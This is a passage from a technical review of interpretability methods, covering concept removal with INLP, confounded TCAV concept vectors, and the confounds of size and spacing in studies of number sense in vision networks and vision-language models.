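The method can repeat these steps, but the reported results come from the first round. An encoder passed if the probe for the removed attribute scored at or below chance and the other probes scored above 75%, a threshold Lovering and Pavlick call arbitrary. The encoders mostly passed, although in the harder version removing layout sometimes also damaged shape.

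Success on this test is partly a result of its design, because the probe and the removal method are both linear classifiers trained on the same classes. The removal therefore deletes much of what the probe reads. A very low score also doesn't mean that removal was complete. After layout was removed from CLIP's Vision Transformer, the layout probe in the easier version scored far below the 33% or so expected if its answers had been unrelated to layout.

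The fourth test applies the same removal but measures its effect on the class readout. With layout removed, the readout should still distinguish a dax from a blick, which differ in shape, but should confuse a dax with a slup. Lovering and Pavlick scored each answer separately for layout, shape and stroke. Every encoder failed, because the class readout still got the removed attribute right far more often than chance. More rounds of INLP damaged all the attributes, including those that were meant to stay.

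### Why the causal test failed

The class readout must have used information that remained after the removal. Two simplified networks show how this can happen. Let layout *L* and shape *S* each be +1 or −1.

- The first has two copies of layout, (*L*, *L*). The probe reads one copy and the class readout uses the other. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *L*), so the probe fails and the readout still works.
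- The second has activations (*L*, *S*, *L*·*S*). The product *L*·*S* has the same average for both layouts, so a linear probe for layout gains nothing from it. Removal leaves (0, *S*, *L*·*S*). A readout that weighs the three activations equally still picks the right class, because shape and the product together determine layout.

The second network resembles an explanation that Lovering and Pavlick suggest. In their explanation, the encoder represents "horizontal" and "oval" but also has a separate symbol for "horizontal oval", and only the combined symbol affects the label. Whether this would satisfy Fodor depends on whether activating the combined symbol also activates its parts.

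They looked for such a sequence across layers and got mixed results. The attributes became recognisable in earlier layers than the classes did, and a class readout at each layer was about as accurate as combining the three probes' answers. On individual images, however, the probes and the readout made different mistakes until the last layer, except perhaps in CLIP's Vision Transformer. These differences don't rule out a causal link, since two classifiers that are both guessing between ovals and rectangles will often disagree.

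Lovering and Pavlick also warn that a failed test could reflect a flaw in the removal method rather than in the representation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) support this concern in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They prove that when a concept and the task are correlated, a probe for the concept may use task features even if the concept's own features would give 100% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then damages the task features, and enough rounds of removal can destroy all the information. This would explain the general damage from repeated INLP.

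Better removal methods now exist. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared three methods on the language model BERT. Removing grammatical dependency labels with INLP cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 9%, but removing the same number of random directions cut it to 5%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used those labels. Mean projection, which removes the differences between the average activations for each label, cut accuracy to 79%, while the matching random removal left it at 94%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a concept, gave similar results.

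Repeating the causal test with mean projection would help distinguish the two simplified networks. In the first network, it would delete both copies of layout, so the readout would fall to chance. In the second, it would leave the product *L*·*S* intact, so the readout would still succeed.

### Newer versions of the tests

The same-type test now has a theory behind it. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what activations must look like if a linear readout trained on some combinations is to work on all of them. For attributes with two values, and assuming that the readout's probabilities don't depend on which combinations were in training, they prove that the activations must be a sum with one term per attribute:

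*h* = *u*(layout) + *u*(shape) + *u*(stroke)

The directions for different attributes must also be at right angles. In such a network, removing layout completely would also remove it from the class readout, because no product term would restore it. The pretrained encoder families CLIP, SigLIP and DINO fit this structure only partially, and those that fit it better generalised better to new combinations. In their earlier study of data scaling, Uselis and colleagues proved that with a sum of this kind, two combinations per attribute value are enough for perfect generalisation. The probes in the harder version of the 2022 test had only one combination per attribute value.

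Other researchers use different interventions. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) replaces generic removal with a target taken from the same classifier's activations on a matched image without the cue. It warns that a decision may still rely on a concept after successful linear removal. *Break It Down* (2023) searches for the part of a network that performs one step of a task and disables that part. For some combinations of network and task, this harmed that step more than the other step, but for others there was little evidence of separate parts.

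Causal tests can also succeed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a small network that decides whether two pairs of items show the same relation ("same" or "different"). A symbolic procedure that compares the items within each pair and then compares the results is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that its steps correspond to causes inside the network.

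Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, use several kinds of evidence to reach one of four verdicts: unsupported, present only, causally used or undetermined. They set the rules using control networks before examining the network being tested. They tried the procedure on 41 cases from language models where they knew the answer. In the 34 cases without causal use, the full procedure wrongly reported it once, compared with 13 times when they treated a readable signal as a used one. The full procedure also identified all seven cases of real use. By these rules, the layout, shape and stroke codes that Lovering and Pavlick found would be "present only" at best.

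## How colour distorts measurements of internal concepts

Removing a direction from a network's activations is one way to test whether the network uses an attribute. Another is to move the activations slightly along a concept vector, a direction that represents an attribute such as "red", and see whether the score for a class rises. If colour and shape are correlated in the images, the vector labelled "red" may partly represent "triangle", and a researcher may conclude that the network uses colour when it uses only shape.

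### Fitting a concept vector and scoring a class

Been Kim and others introduced this method in 2018 as "testing with concept activation vectors", or TCAV. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes it and examines how it goes wrong. TCAV treats the network as two parts joined at a chosen layer. The first part turns an image *x* into activations *g*(*x*), and the second turns those activations into a score *h*ₖ for each class *k*.

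1. The researcher collects positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which are usually random images of the kind the network was trained on.
2. The network computes the activations *a* = *g*(*x*) for every image in both sets.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. It looks for a vector *v* and a number *b* such that *v*·*a* + *b* is above zero for the positive examples and at or below zero for the negative ones. In practice it gets about 80–95% of them right. The concept vector is *v*, which points from the negative side of the boundary to the positive side.
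4. For each image of class *k*, the researcher calculates how fast the class score changes as the activations move along *v*. This is the directional derivative:

   *S*(*x*) = lim_{ε→0} [*h*ₖ(*g*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*ₖ(*g*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*ₖ(*g*(*x*)) · *v*

5. The TCAV score is the proportion of the class's images for which the derivative is positive:

   TCAV = (number of images in class *k* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images in class *k*)

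A vector with no connection to the class usually scores about 0.5. To check that a result wasn't due to chance, Nicolson and colleagues fitted 30 vectors for each concept, each with a different random set of negatives. They compared the scores with those of vectors fitted to separate one random set from another, and accepted a difference if its *p* value was below 0.01.

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each derivative, so a concept that barely raises the class score in every image gets the same TCAV score, 1, as a concept that decides the class.

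### An example with two activations

Suppose that each image shows one object and that the chosen layer has only two activations. The first is 1 if the object is red and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it is a triangle and 0 otherwise. The network has separated the two attributes perfectly. The images used to fit the vectors, however, mostly show red and triangle together:

| Object | Activations | Share of images |
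|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | (1, 1) | 45% |
| Red object of another shape | (1, 0) | 5% |
| Triangle of another colour | (0, 1) | 5% |
| Neither red nor a triangle | (0, 0) | 45% |

The easiest vector to calculate is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend this version, which they call a pattern-based vector. Red objects average (1, 0.9) and the others average (0, 0.1), so the vector for "red" is (1, 0.8). By the same calculation, the vector for "triangle" is (0.8, 1). The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is

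(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) / (1² + 0.8²) = 1.6 / 1.64 ≈ 0.98

which corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees.

Now let the score for the class "triangle" be three times the second activation. Repainting an object doesn't change this score. Its gradient is (0, 3) for every image, so the directional derivative is 3 for the "triangle" vector and 0 × 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for the "red" vector. Both derivatives are positive for every image, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1. If all four kinds of object had been equally common, the "red" vector would have been (1, 0) and its derivative would have been zero.

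A linear classifier can give a purer vector than the difference of averages, depending on how noisy the activations are. If each activation also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, a least-squares classifier gives "red" a vector proportional to (1, 0.73). If the standard deviation is 0.1, the vector is about (1, 0.08), and the cosine similarity between "red" and "triangle" falls to 0.16. But this small tilt is enough to make the derivative for "red" positive in every image, so its TCAV score is still 1, which is completely wrong.

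### Red and triangle in the Elements images

Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called Elements to study such mixtures in trained networks. Each image contains four objects. In the simple version, each object is red, green or blue; spotted, striped or solid; and a square, circle, triangle or plus. The 69 classes are all the combinations of two or three of these values, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". An image belongs to every class that describes at least one of its objects.

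They trained convolutional networks of the same design on three versions that differed only in how red and triangle were linked, and compared the concept vectors. (In the Elements experiments, the vectors came from linear classifiers.)

| Link in the training images | Shapes of red objects | Colours of triangles | Cosine similarity of "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | all four | red, green, blue | no positive association |
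| Only triangles are red | triangle | red, green, blue | slightly positive |
| Always together | triangle | red | almost as high as between two "red" vectors |

The similarity rose with the strength of the link. This was inevitable in the last version, because the labels for "contains a red object" and "contains a triangle" apply to the same images.

The middle version is harder to interpret because the mixture could come from the network or from the images used to fit the vectors. The positive examples for "red" were images of four red objects whose other attributes followed the dataset, which in this version apparently means four red triangles. As in the two-activation example, the "red" vector could then partly represent "triangle" even if the network represented the two concepts separately.

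A second measurement has the same problem. Nicolson and colleagues call one concept's vector entangled with a second concept if images containing the second concept score higher on that vector than images without that concept. Images of triangles scored about the same as random images on the "red" vector in the independent version, but higher in the other two. However, triangles are more often red than other objects are in those two versions, so even a vector that stood purely for red would give triangles higher scores on average. A better test would use only green and blue triangles.

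Vectors for different colours tended to point in opposing directions. Nicolson and colleagues take this as evidence that the network encodes that an object cannot have two colours, so that "red" also means "not green" and "not blue". The measurement method may explain some of this opposition. If a dataset has *k* equally common colours, and each colour's vector is measured relative to the average image, the *k* vectors roughly sum to zero. If the network also represents the colours symmetrically, any two of the vectors have a cosine similarity of −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. The opposition was indeed weaker in a version of Elements with six colours.

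### The score for red on striped triangles

The label "striped triangles" depends on texture and shape, not colour. When red and triangle were independent, only the "stripes" and "triangle" vectors had high TCAV scores for this class across several layers. When only triangles were red, "red" had a high score too.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for red was misleading. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network misclassified none of them. They therefore think it unlikely that the network used red for this class.

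How much this shows depends on the colours of the striped triangles. The rules of this version allow green and blue triangles, so the 2,374 images presumably included some, but the paper gives no breakdown by colour. The rules don't determine the breakdown either, because some combinations must have been more common than others. If all allowed objects were equally common, about 38% of the images would contain a striped triangle, but 47% did. A green striped triangle may also have appeared beside a red object, since each image has four objects. A more useful figure would be the accuracy on images that contain a striped triangle and nothing red. If that was also 100%, the network did not need red to recognise a striped triangle.

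The network may still have used red. It could have treated red as a substitute for triangle. Every red object in this version is a triangle, so a network that followed the rule "striped, and either red or a triangle" would label all 2,374 images correctly, and its high TCAV score for red would be accurate. The network could also have added a small amount to the class score for red objects without changing any of its answers.

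Each possibility can be tested separately. A striped red square is a held-out combination in this version, and a network that used red as a substitute would call it a striped triangle. Comparing the class scores of two striped triangles that differ only in colour, one green and one red, would show whether red raises the score. The high score for red is probably an artefact of the mixed vector, but until someone runs these tests, the evidence for this is weaker than an error count of zero suggests.

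The experiment therefore illustrates two errors. One is to treat a mixed vector as if it represented only one concept. The other is to conclude that the network uses a concept when it doesn't. The first error often leads to the second, but a mixed vector can also give the right answer by accident, as it would if the network did use red.

### Digits with useful and useless colours

A method that measures reliance on colour should also detect it when present. To test this, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, made two coloured versions of MNIST. In one, each digit had its own pair of colours, so colour helped identify the digit, while in the other the colours were random. They trained AlexNet networks on such images.

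They used a second classifier for each pair of colours instead of a concept vector. It had the same structure as the part of the network after the chosen layer, started from the same weights and learned to detect the colours from the same activations. Its training images were digits with shuffled pixels, which kept the colours but destroyed the shapes. This removes one source of mixing, because the classifier cannot learn the shape of a 1 when it should be learning the colours that go with 1.

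They then ran the network and the colour classifier on a set of unlabelled images and compared the outputs. A colour pair counts as necessary for a class if the network never chooses the class when the colour classifier finds the colours absent. The score for this relationship runs from 0 to 1, and is 0.5 when the outputs are unrelated and evenly spread. For the network with useful hints, the colours of the digit 1 scored 0.86 as necessary for the class "1", and their absence scored 0.93 as necessary for the class "0". Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili illustrate useful and useless hints with captioned photographs of cats and dogs. A "dog" caption scored 0.98 as necessary for the class "dog" when the captions matched the animals, and showed no clear relationship when the captions were random words. They report that the coloured digits gave similar results.

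The researchers call these relationships causal, but the score measures only how well two sets of outputs agree. If the unlabelled images keep the link between colour and digit, a network that uses only shape will also output "1" only when the right colours are present, and the score will be high. The same network will score near 0.5 on images with random colours. The comparison is therefore fair only if both networks are given the same images, with digits and colours combined at random. One of the caption experiments did include both animals with both captions.

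That experiment also tested directional derivatives of the kind TCAV uses. In the training data, no dog had a "cat" caption, so the caption should count against the class "dog". The derivatives were positive for every image, which suggests that the caption counts in favour of "dog". The agreement score correctly indicated the negative relationship, at 0.96.

Concept vectors can also miss a colour that a network uses. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili gave each digit two colours as far apart as possible, such as a shade of blue and a shade of red for 1. The average of two opposite colours is close to the average of all the colours, so in an early layer the difference of averages could be almost zero. A straight boundary in colour space cannot separate such a pair from the other colours either. With the captions, a linear classifier on the third layer of AlexNet failed to find relationships that the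 larger classifier scored at 0.78 and 0.89.

### When a colour shortcut leaves fewer concepts to find

A measurement may also fail to find a concept because the network never learned it. Hermann and Lampinen's networks encoded shape less clearly after training with a predictive colour, and Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, found a related effect with a different measure. They divide an image into regions and ask how much the network's score depends on several regions appearing together. For a set of regions *A*, the interaction is

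*I*(*A*) = Σ_{*T*⊆*A*} (−1)^{|*A*|−|*T*|} · *f*(*x*_*T*)

where |*A*| is the number of regions in *A* and *f*(*x*_*T*) is the network's score when only the regions in *T* are visible. The researchers cover the rest with average values. For two regions, such as a beak and a wing, the formula becomes

*I* = *f*(both) − *f*(beak only) − *f*(wing only) + *f*(neither)

If the score is 1 when both parts are visible and 0 otherwise, the interaction is 1. If the network just adds one point for each blue region, and both parts are blue, the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

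Li and Zhang trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-13 to distinguish photographs of birds from patches of background. They also trained these architectures on modified images in which all the birds were blue and all the backgrounds were red. Interactions among several image regions made up a smaller share of total interaction strength in the networks trained on the modified images than in those trained on the originals. Li and Zhang conclude that the colour shortcut reduced the networks to simple models that did not encode interactions between parts of the image.

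The measure shows that the networks combined regions less, but not that colour was the reason. Any cue a network can add up region by region, such as brightness or a fine texture, would have the same effect. The researchers can attribute the change to colour because they changed nothing else. So for the disc images, a weak vector for "three" may be accurate if the colour of one disc gives the answer.

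### Choosing the negative examples

A concept vector represents whatever distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones, so the negative examples are the first thing to check. Comparing red triangles with random images gives a mixture of "red" and "triangle". In the two-activation example, comparing red triangles with green triangles gives (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), which represents only "red". Comparing green triangles with green squares gives a vector that represents only "triangle".

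All these objects occur in the version of Elements in which only triangles are red, so a researcher could fit both vectors without showing the network an unfamiliar combination. Any remaining similarity between the vectors would then come from the network. When red and triangle always occur together, there are no green triangles or red squares, and any that the researcher drew would be unfamiliar to the network.

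Nicolson and colleagues found that negative examples also mattered in photographs of skin lesions. With random images as negatives, linear classifiers for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives were images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, but the vectors became harder to interpret. The vector for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues suggested this was because both vectors used the same negatives. Each may have captured the presence of visible blood vessels rather than their regularity. They concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores.

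The same could happen with colour. A vector fitted to separate red discs from grey ones may represent "coloured" rather than "red", and would then be similar to a vector for "blue" fitted against the same grey discs. High accuracy does not rule this out, since a vector for "coloured" could separate red from grey perfectly.

### Testing the method where the answer is known

Linear classifiers can produce misleading vectors even when attributes are independent. For example, a concept might change only the first of two activations, while unrelated variation affects both together. A classifier can then separate positive and negative examples better by subtracting some of the second activation, because this cancels part of the shared variation. If shared variation adds 0.5 to each activation's variance and independent variation adds 0.1, the best linear classifier has weights of (1, −0.83). A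 class score that depends only on the second activation would then seem to fall when the concept is present. The difference of averages gives the correct direction, (1, 0), because the unrelated variation averages out.

Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on a rebuilt version of FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset of birds with interchangeable parts. They defined each of ten classes by one part, such as a particular wing or beak, and chose the other parts at random. A network can classify these birds accurately only by using the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Vectors from the difference of averages gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible for all three networks. Vectors from linear classifiers did the same for ResNet-18, but fell short for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. In some images of VGG16's "wing" class, noise in the classifier's vector reversed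 the sign.

This test checks whether the method finds concepts that the network needs, but not whether it raises false alarms, because the reported scores cover only the defining parts. A method that gave every part an extreme score would pass. The parts were also independent, so the test doesn't apply to linked attributes such as "red" and "triangle" in Elements. When attributes are linked, the difference of averages includes both, and in the two-activation example it gave a more mixed vector than the classifier did. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work. They also note that classifier weights may be the better choice for detecting whether a concept is present, as in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then use them to choose the class.

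A designer could extend the FunnyBirds test by linking a second part to the defining part in some versions, as Elements links red to triangle, and reporting the scores for both. The designer would need to check separately whether the network uses the second part, since the link would make it a possible shortcut.

### Comparing layers, images and repainted objects

Scores from a single layer can be unreliable. Nicolson and colleagues measured whether layers agreed on the direction of a concept's influence, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (complete agreement). In the simple version of Elements, the average over 690 concept-class pairs was 0.84, but 23% of the pairs scored 0.5 or less. Even when layers agree, the vector may still be mixed, because the same images can skew it in every layer.

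Researchers often check what a direction or an output unit stands for by looking at the images that activate it most, which can hide a confounding attribute. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images with the highest output for "square" were all large squares, with no sign of the link to position. But among six images with an output near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, so position had apparently raised the output for shapes that were not squares. Six images are only an illustration, but the same reasoning would apply to colour, because when an image has both the right shape and the right colour, we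 can't tell which of them raised the output.

Matched pairs measure the effect of colour without a concept vector. They don't show how the network represents red or in which layer, which is why researchers fit a vector. But if repainting an object doesn't change the class score and the "red" vector still gets a high TCAV score, the error is in the vector.

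## Size, area and spacing in counting tests

A designer can repaint a disc and leave the rest of the image as it was, but adding a disc always changes something besides number. Two identities show why:

total area = number × area of one item

number = density × area of the field

The field is the region where the program places the items, and density is the number of items per unit area of the field. If the number of items doubles, their total area or the area of each item has to change, and so does the density or the area of the field.

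A dot with a radius of 5 pixels covers about 79 pixels, so going from four dots to eight doubles the total area from 314 pixels to 628. A network could tell the two images apart by adding up coloured pixels. If the designer holds total area at 314 pixels, each of the eight dots has a radius of only about 3.5 pixels, so the size of a single dot predicts the number of dots. The total perimeter still rises.

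| Held fixed from four dots to eight | Radius of each dot | Total area | Total perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item size | 5 → 5 | 314 → 628 | 126 → 251 |
| Total area | 5 → 3.5 | 314 → 314 | 126 → 178 |
| Total perimeter | 5 → 2.5 | 314 → 157 | 126 → 126 |

Spacing also changes with the number of dots when the field stays the same size. Four dots in a field of 100 by 100 pixels have 2,500 pixels of field each, and eight dots have 1,250. To keep the density constant, the designer has to double the field's area.

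Holding total area constant can create a strong link between item area and number. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses* measured this link in dot images of a kind common in brain-imaging studies. When total area was constant, item area had a correlation of −0.89 with the logarithm of number. A designer can mix images with constant item size and images with constant total area, so that neither quantity predicts number in both kinds of image. A network could still divide total area by average item area, but the result is the number itself, so this would not be a shortcut.

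### Separating number from size and spacing

DeWind, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling the approximate number system*, dealt with the same problem in tests of people, who judge which of two groups of dots has more. DeWind (2014), in *The Neural Basis of the Number Sense*, gives the derivation. On a logarithmic scale, number is a difference between two quantities, and the sum of the same two quantities is a separate coordinate at right angles to it:

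log *n* = log(total area) − log(item area)

log Size = log(total area) + log(item area)

The same construction works for spacing, where sparsity is the area of field per item (the inverse of density):

log *n* = log(field area) − log(sparsity)

log Spacing = log(field area) + log(sparsity)

Changing Size alone enlarges or shrinks the dots without changing their number, and changing Spacing alone moves them apart or closer together. Changing number alone still has to change total area, item area or both, and these coordinates split the change equally between them. With Size fixed, doubling the number multiplies total area by √2 and divides item area by √2, so four dots of radius 5 become eight of radius 4.2.

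DeWind built a dataset from these coordinates in four steps:

1. He let number, Size and Spacing each vary by a factor of four and divided each range into 13 levels, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Number ran from 8 to 32.
2. He combined seven of the numbers with seven Sizes and seven Spacings, and the other six numbers with six of each. This gave 343 + 216 = 559 combinations.
3. The program converted each combination into areas. Item area is √(Size/*n*), and field area is √(*n* × Spacing).
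4. It drew the dots at random places in a circular field, at least one pixel apart.

When number and Size are independent and vary over equal ranges, as here, number still correlates with total area at about 0.71 and with item area at about −0.71 (on logarithmic scales). A network trained on such images could therefore score above chance using total area. Sampling from the coordinates doesn't remove these correlations, but it allows a regression to estimate which properties influence the answers.

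In the experiment, each participant saw two groups of dots for a quarter of a second and chose the side with more. The regression predicts the probability of choosing the right-hand side:

*P*(right) = (1 − γ) · Φ(β₀ + β_n log₂ *r*_n + β_Size log₂ *r*_Size + β_Spacing log₂ *r*_Spacing) + γ/2

Each *r* is the ratio of the right-hand value to the left-hand one, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant β₀ allows for a preference for one side, and γ is the share of trials on which the participant guesses. Substituting the definitions above gives the weights for someone who responds to only one quantity.

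| Quantity the answers follow | β_n : β_Size : β_Spacing |
|---|---|
| Number | 1 : 0 : 0 |
| Total area | 1 : 1 : 0 |
| Item area | −1 : 1 : 0 |
| Total perimeter | 3 : 1 : 0 |
| Field area | 1 : 0 : 1 |
| Density | 1 : 0 : −1 |

DeWind's imaginary participant has weights of about 2.36 for number and 0.5 each for Size and Spacing. This participant would be right 66% of the time when comparing 9 dots with 8 of the same Size and Spacing. If the group of 9 has half the Size and half the Spacing of the other, accuracy falls to 27%, well below chance. A test made only of trials like the second would suggest that the participant cannot judge number, even though number is by far the strongest influence on their answers.

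Among the 20 adults DeWind tested, no single quantity fully explained anyone's choices, but the number of dots came closest for 18 of them. Most judged dots to be more numerous when they were larger and more widely spaced. Training can reduce such a bias. In another of his experiments, accuracy was at first 24 percentage points higher when the more numerous group also had the larger total area. After several sessions with feedback, there was no reliable difference.

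The method also works for networks, because it needs only the images and the answers. *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (2020) fitted the same kind of regression to the answers of humans and networks.

### Images with single-pixel dots

Śluzek (2022), in *Insights into Neural Architectures for Learning Numerical Concepts from Simple Visual Data*, used images of 7 by 7 pixels, each with one to six dots. Half had bright dots on a dark background and half the reverse, with slight variation in brightness. Every dot was a single pixel, so the dots' total area in pixels equals their number, and adding up the bright pixels on a dark background, or the dark pixels on a bright one, gives the answer.

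A small convolutional network learned to name the number of dots with 99.7% test accuracy, and a small fully connected one with 99.2%. The networks could have reached these scores by either counting dots or measuring area. Images that mixed one-pixel and two-pixel dots would show which they did.

Śluzek also grouped the six numbers into classes. When each class consisted of consecutive numbers, such as 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, both types of network scored about 99% or more. A network that has the sum of the lit pixels can do this task just by comparing that sum with a few thresholds. Most classes with gaps were much harder. For these, Śluzek tried adding a layer of six units before the output, one intended for each number.

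| Classes | Convolutional | Convolutional with number layer | Fully connected | Fully connected with number layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 50.0% | 83.3% | 60.5% | 58.5% |
| 3 and 4, or the rest | 66.7% | 99.4% | 74.4% | no real improvement |
| 3 and 6, or the rest | 99.97% | almost perfect | 63.3% | 64.9% |

A network that always gives the same answer scores 50% on odd or even and 66.7% on "3 and 4, or the rest". The added layer helped the convolutional network with both tasks, although the network still misclassified one image in six on the odd-or-even task.

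The gaps alone don't explain the difficulty. The plain convolutional network learned to pick out 3 and 6 almost perfectly and did about as well with 2 and 6. It failed to learn 3 and 4, even though the correct answer changes only twice between 1 and 6 for that pair and three times for each of the others. Śluzek doesn't explain these exceptions. In the successful convolutional networks he inspected, one filter in the first layer detected isolated pixels and one in the second added up the results. The network that failed on odd and even numbers had no clear detector in its first layer, so training probably failed to find a solution that the network's design allowed.

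### Number-selective units in trained and untrained networks

Researchers have also looked for number inside networks that never learned to count. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. They then showed it 336 images of 1 to 30 dots and recorded the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer. The images came in three sets, with seven images for each number in each set:

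- In the standard set, dots had a radius of about 7 pixels, so total area rose about thirtyfold from 1 dot to 30.
- The first control set held total area at 1,200 pixels and the average distance between dots at 90 to 100 pixels. Item area therefore fell from 1,200 pixels to 40.
- The second control set used circles, rectangles, ellipses and triangles. For more than four items, it kept the convex hull (the smallest convex outline around all the items) the same.

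A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers, but neither its overall response nor its response to number differed significantly between sets. A unit that added up lit pixels should fail this test, because its response would rise with number in the standard set and stay level in the first control set. Nasr and colleagues found that 3,601 units (9.6%) passed. Each responded most to one preferred number and less to numbers further away, as neurons in monkeys do. A small network given only these units' responses learned to judge whether two images had the same number of dots, with 81% accuracy (guessing would give 50%).

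In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) objected that seven images per number and set were too few. When they used 20, only about 2% of the units passed, and at 80 none did. With the original seven, 12.8% of units passed in an untrained network with random weights. They concluded that the claim of a spontaneous number sense was wrong.

Chance alone is unlikely to have produced the original result, because only about 1% of the units, or some 370, would have passed if they had responded to nothing in the images. More likely, many units responded to number together with size or spacing, and seven images were too few to detect the influence of either. The criterion counts a non-significant effect as no effect, so it becomes stricter as the number of images grows, and with enough images even a slight influence of size disqualifies a unit.

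Zhang and Wu's second experiment shows that a network can carry information about number even when none of its units pass. They trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots, and it scored 95.6% on images like those in training. About 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per number and set, so units can meet the criterion. When the dots varied 50% more in size, no unit passed at that sample size. Accuracy fell to 64.2%, but guessing among the 16 possible answers would have scored only about 6%. The lack of passing units therefore shows that no unit responds to number alone, which is a weaker conclusion than Zhang and Wu's. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the network's answers depended on dot size, although accuracy stayed high for one, two and four dots.

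Zhang and Wu took selective units in an untrained network as a sign of a faulty test, but other researchers took them as a discovery. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, which destroys what it has learned, and still found units tuned to number across three sets of dot images. Gwangsu Kim and others in the group published a fuller study in 2021. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021) treats the trained and untrained results together as evidence that a number sense can arise from the way a visual system is built.

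*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes how number-tuned units could arise without training, as weighted sums of units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls. If one input rises until there are eight dots and then levels off, while another stays level until eight and then falls, their sum peaks at eight. Under this explanation, the inputs could follow either number or something that changes with it, such as area. Nasr and colleagues report that removing the steadily rising and falling units left the tuned ones almost unchanged. But they removed only units that had passed the test for number selectivity, so units that rose with both number and size would have remained.

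Later papers link number coding to training or to network design. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (2023) found that number coding in AlexNet depended on training when the images were natural scenes. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* (2022) tested a simple network along DeWind's coordinates and attributed a sense of number to an operation that divides each unit's response by the activity around it.

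### Number, area and spacing in vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question, and answer in words. They can report a number without any training on the test images, so they can't learn a shortcut from a link between size and number in the test set. They may still have learned one in earlier training. *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tests for such shortcuts with a benchmark of 10,800 synthetic images, each on a white canvas of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

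Each image shows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 apples, butterflies or human figures, or simplified versions of them. There are 50 images for each combination of number, category and condition. For every image, the program records item area, total area, the area of the convex hull, average sparsity and the position of each item. Fu and colleagues tested seven open models released between 2021 and 2025. Four scored between 71% and 84% overall, and the other three between 16% and 27%. The table gives the average accuracy of each group in the six conditions.

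| Condition | What the program does | Four stronger models | Three weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Item area fixed at 2,500 pixels, random positions | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Size-Incongruent | Total area fixed at 250,000 pixels | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Space-Incongruent | Item area as in Baseline, convex hull of roughly fixed perimeter | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| Texture-Ablated | Baseline positions and sizes, plain silhouettes | 72.1% | 18.2% |
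| Shape-Ablated | The same, with coloured dots | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Colour-Ablated | The same, with grey dots | 80.9% | 17.8% |

A model that judged number by total area would give the same answer to every Size-Incongruent image and score about 8%, the chance level. A model that used the extent of the group would do equally badly on the Space-Incongruent images. The stronger models did about as well in both conditions as in the Baseline, so they cannot be relying mainly on either quantity. Their scores fell more when silhouettes replaced the textured objects, and recovered when dots replaced the silhouettes.

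The weaker models may have gained 12 points in the Size-Incongruent condition because larger items were easier to detect, so the gain doesn't show that total area had misled them. The condition fixes total area at 250,000 pixels, which makes the items as small as in the Baseline only when there are 100 of them. Four items are each 25 times as large as a Baseline item, and a single item is 100 times as large. CLIP shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves a Baseline item about 11 pixels wide. Images with up to 29 items, all of one larger size, would test whether item size explains the gain, because total area would again rise with number.

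The stronger models' errors depended far more on the number of items than on the condition. Their average accuracy was 94.9% for one to four items, 85.6% for 5 to 18 and 52.2% for 29 to 100. Above 50 items, all the models tended to answer too low. Models could reach even the 85.6% without counting exactly, because they chose from a list of answers in which 11 is followed by 18. The stronger models' wrong answers were off by 31–36% of the true number on average, about the distance to a neighbouring answer on the list.

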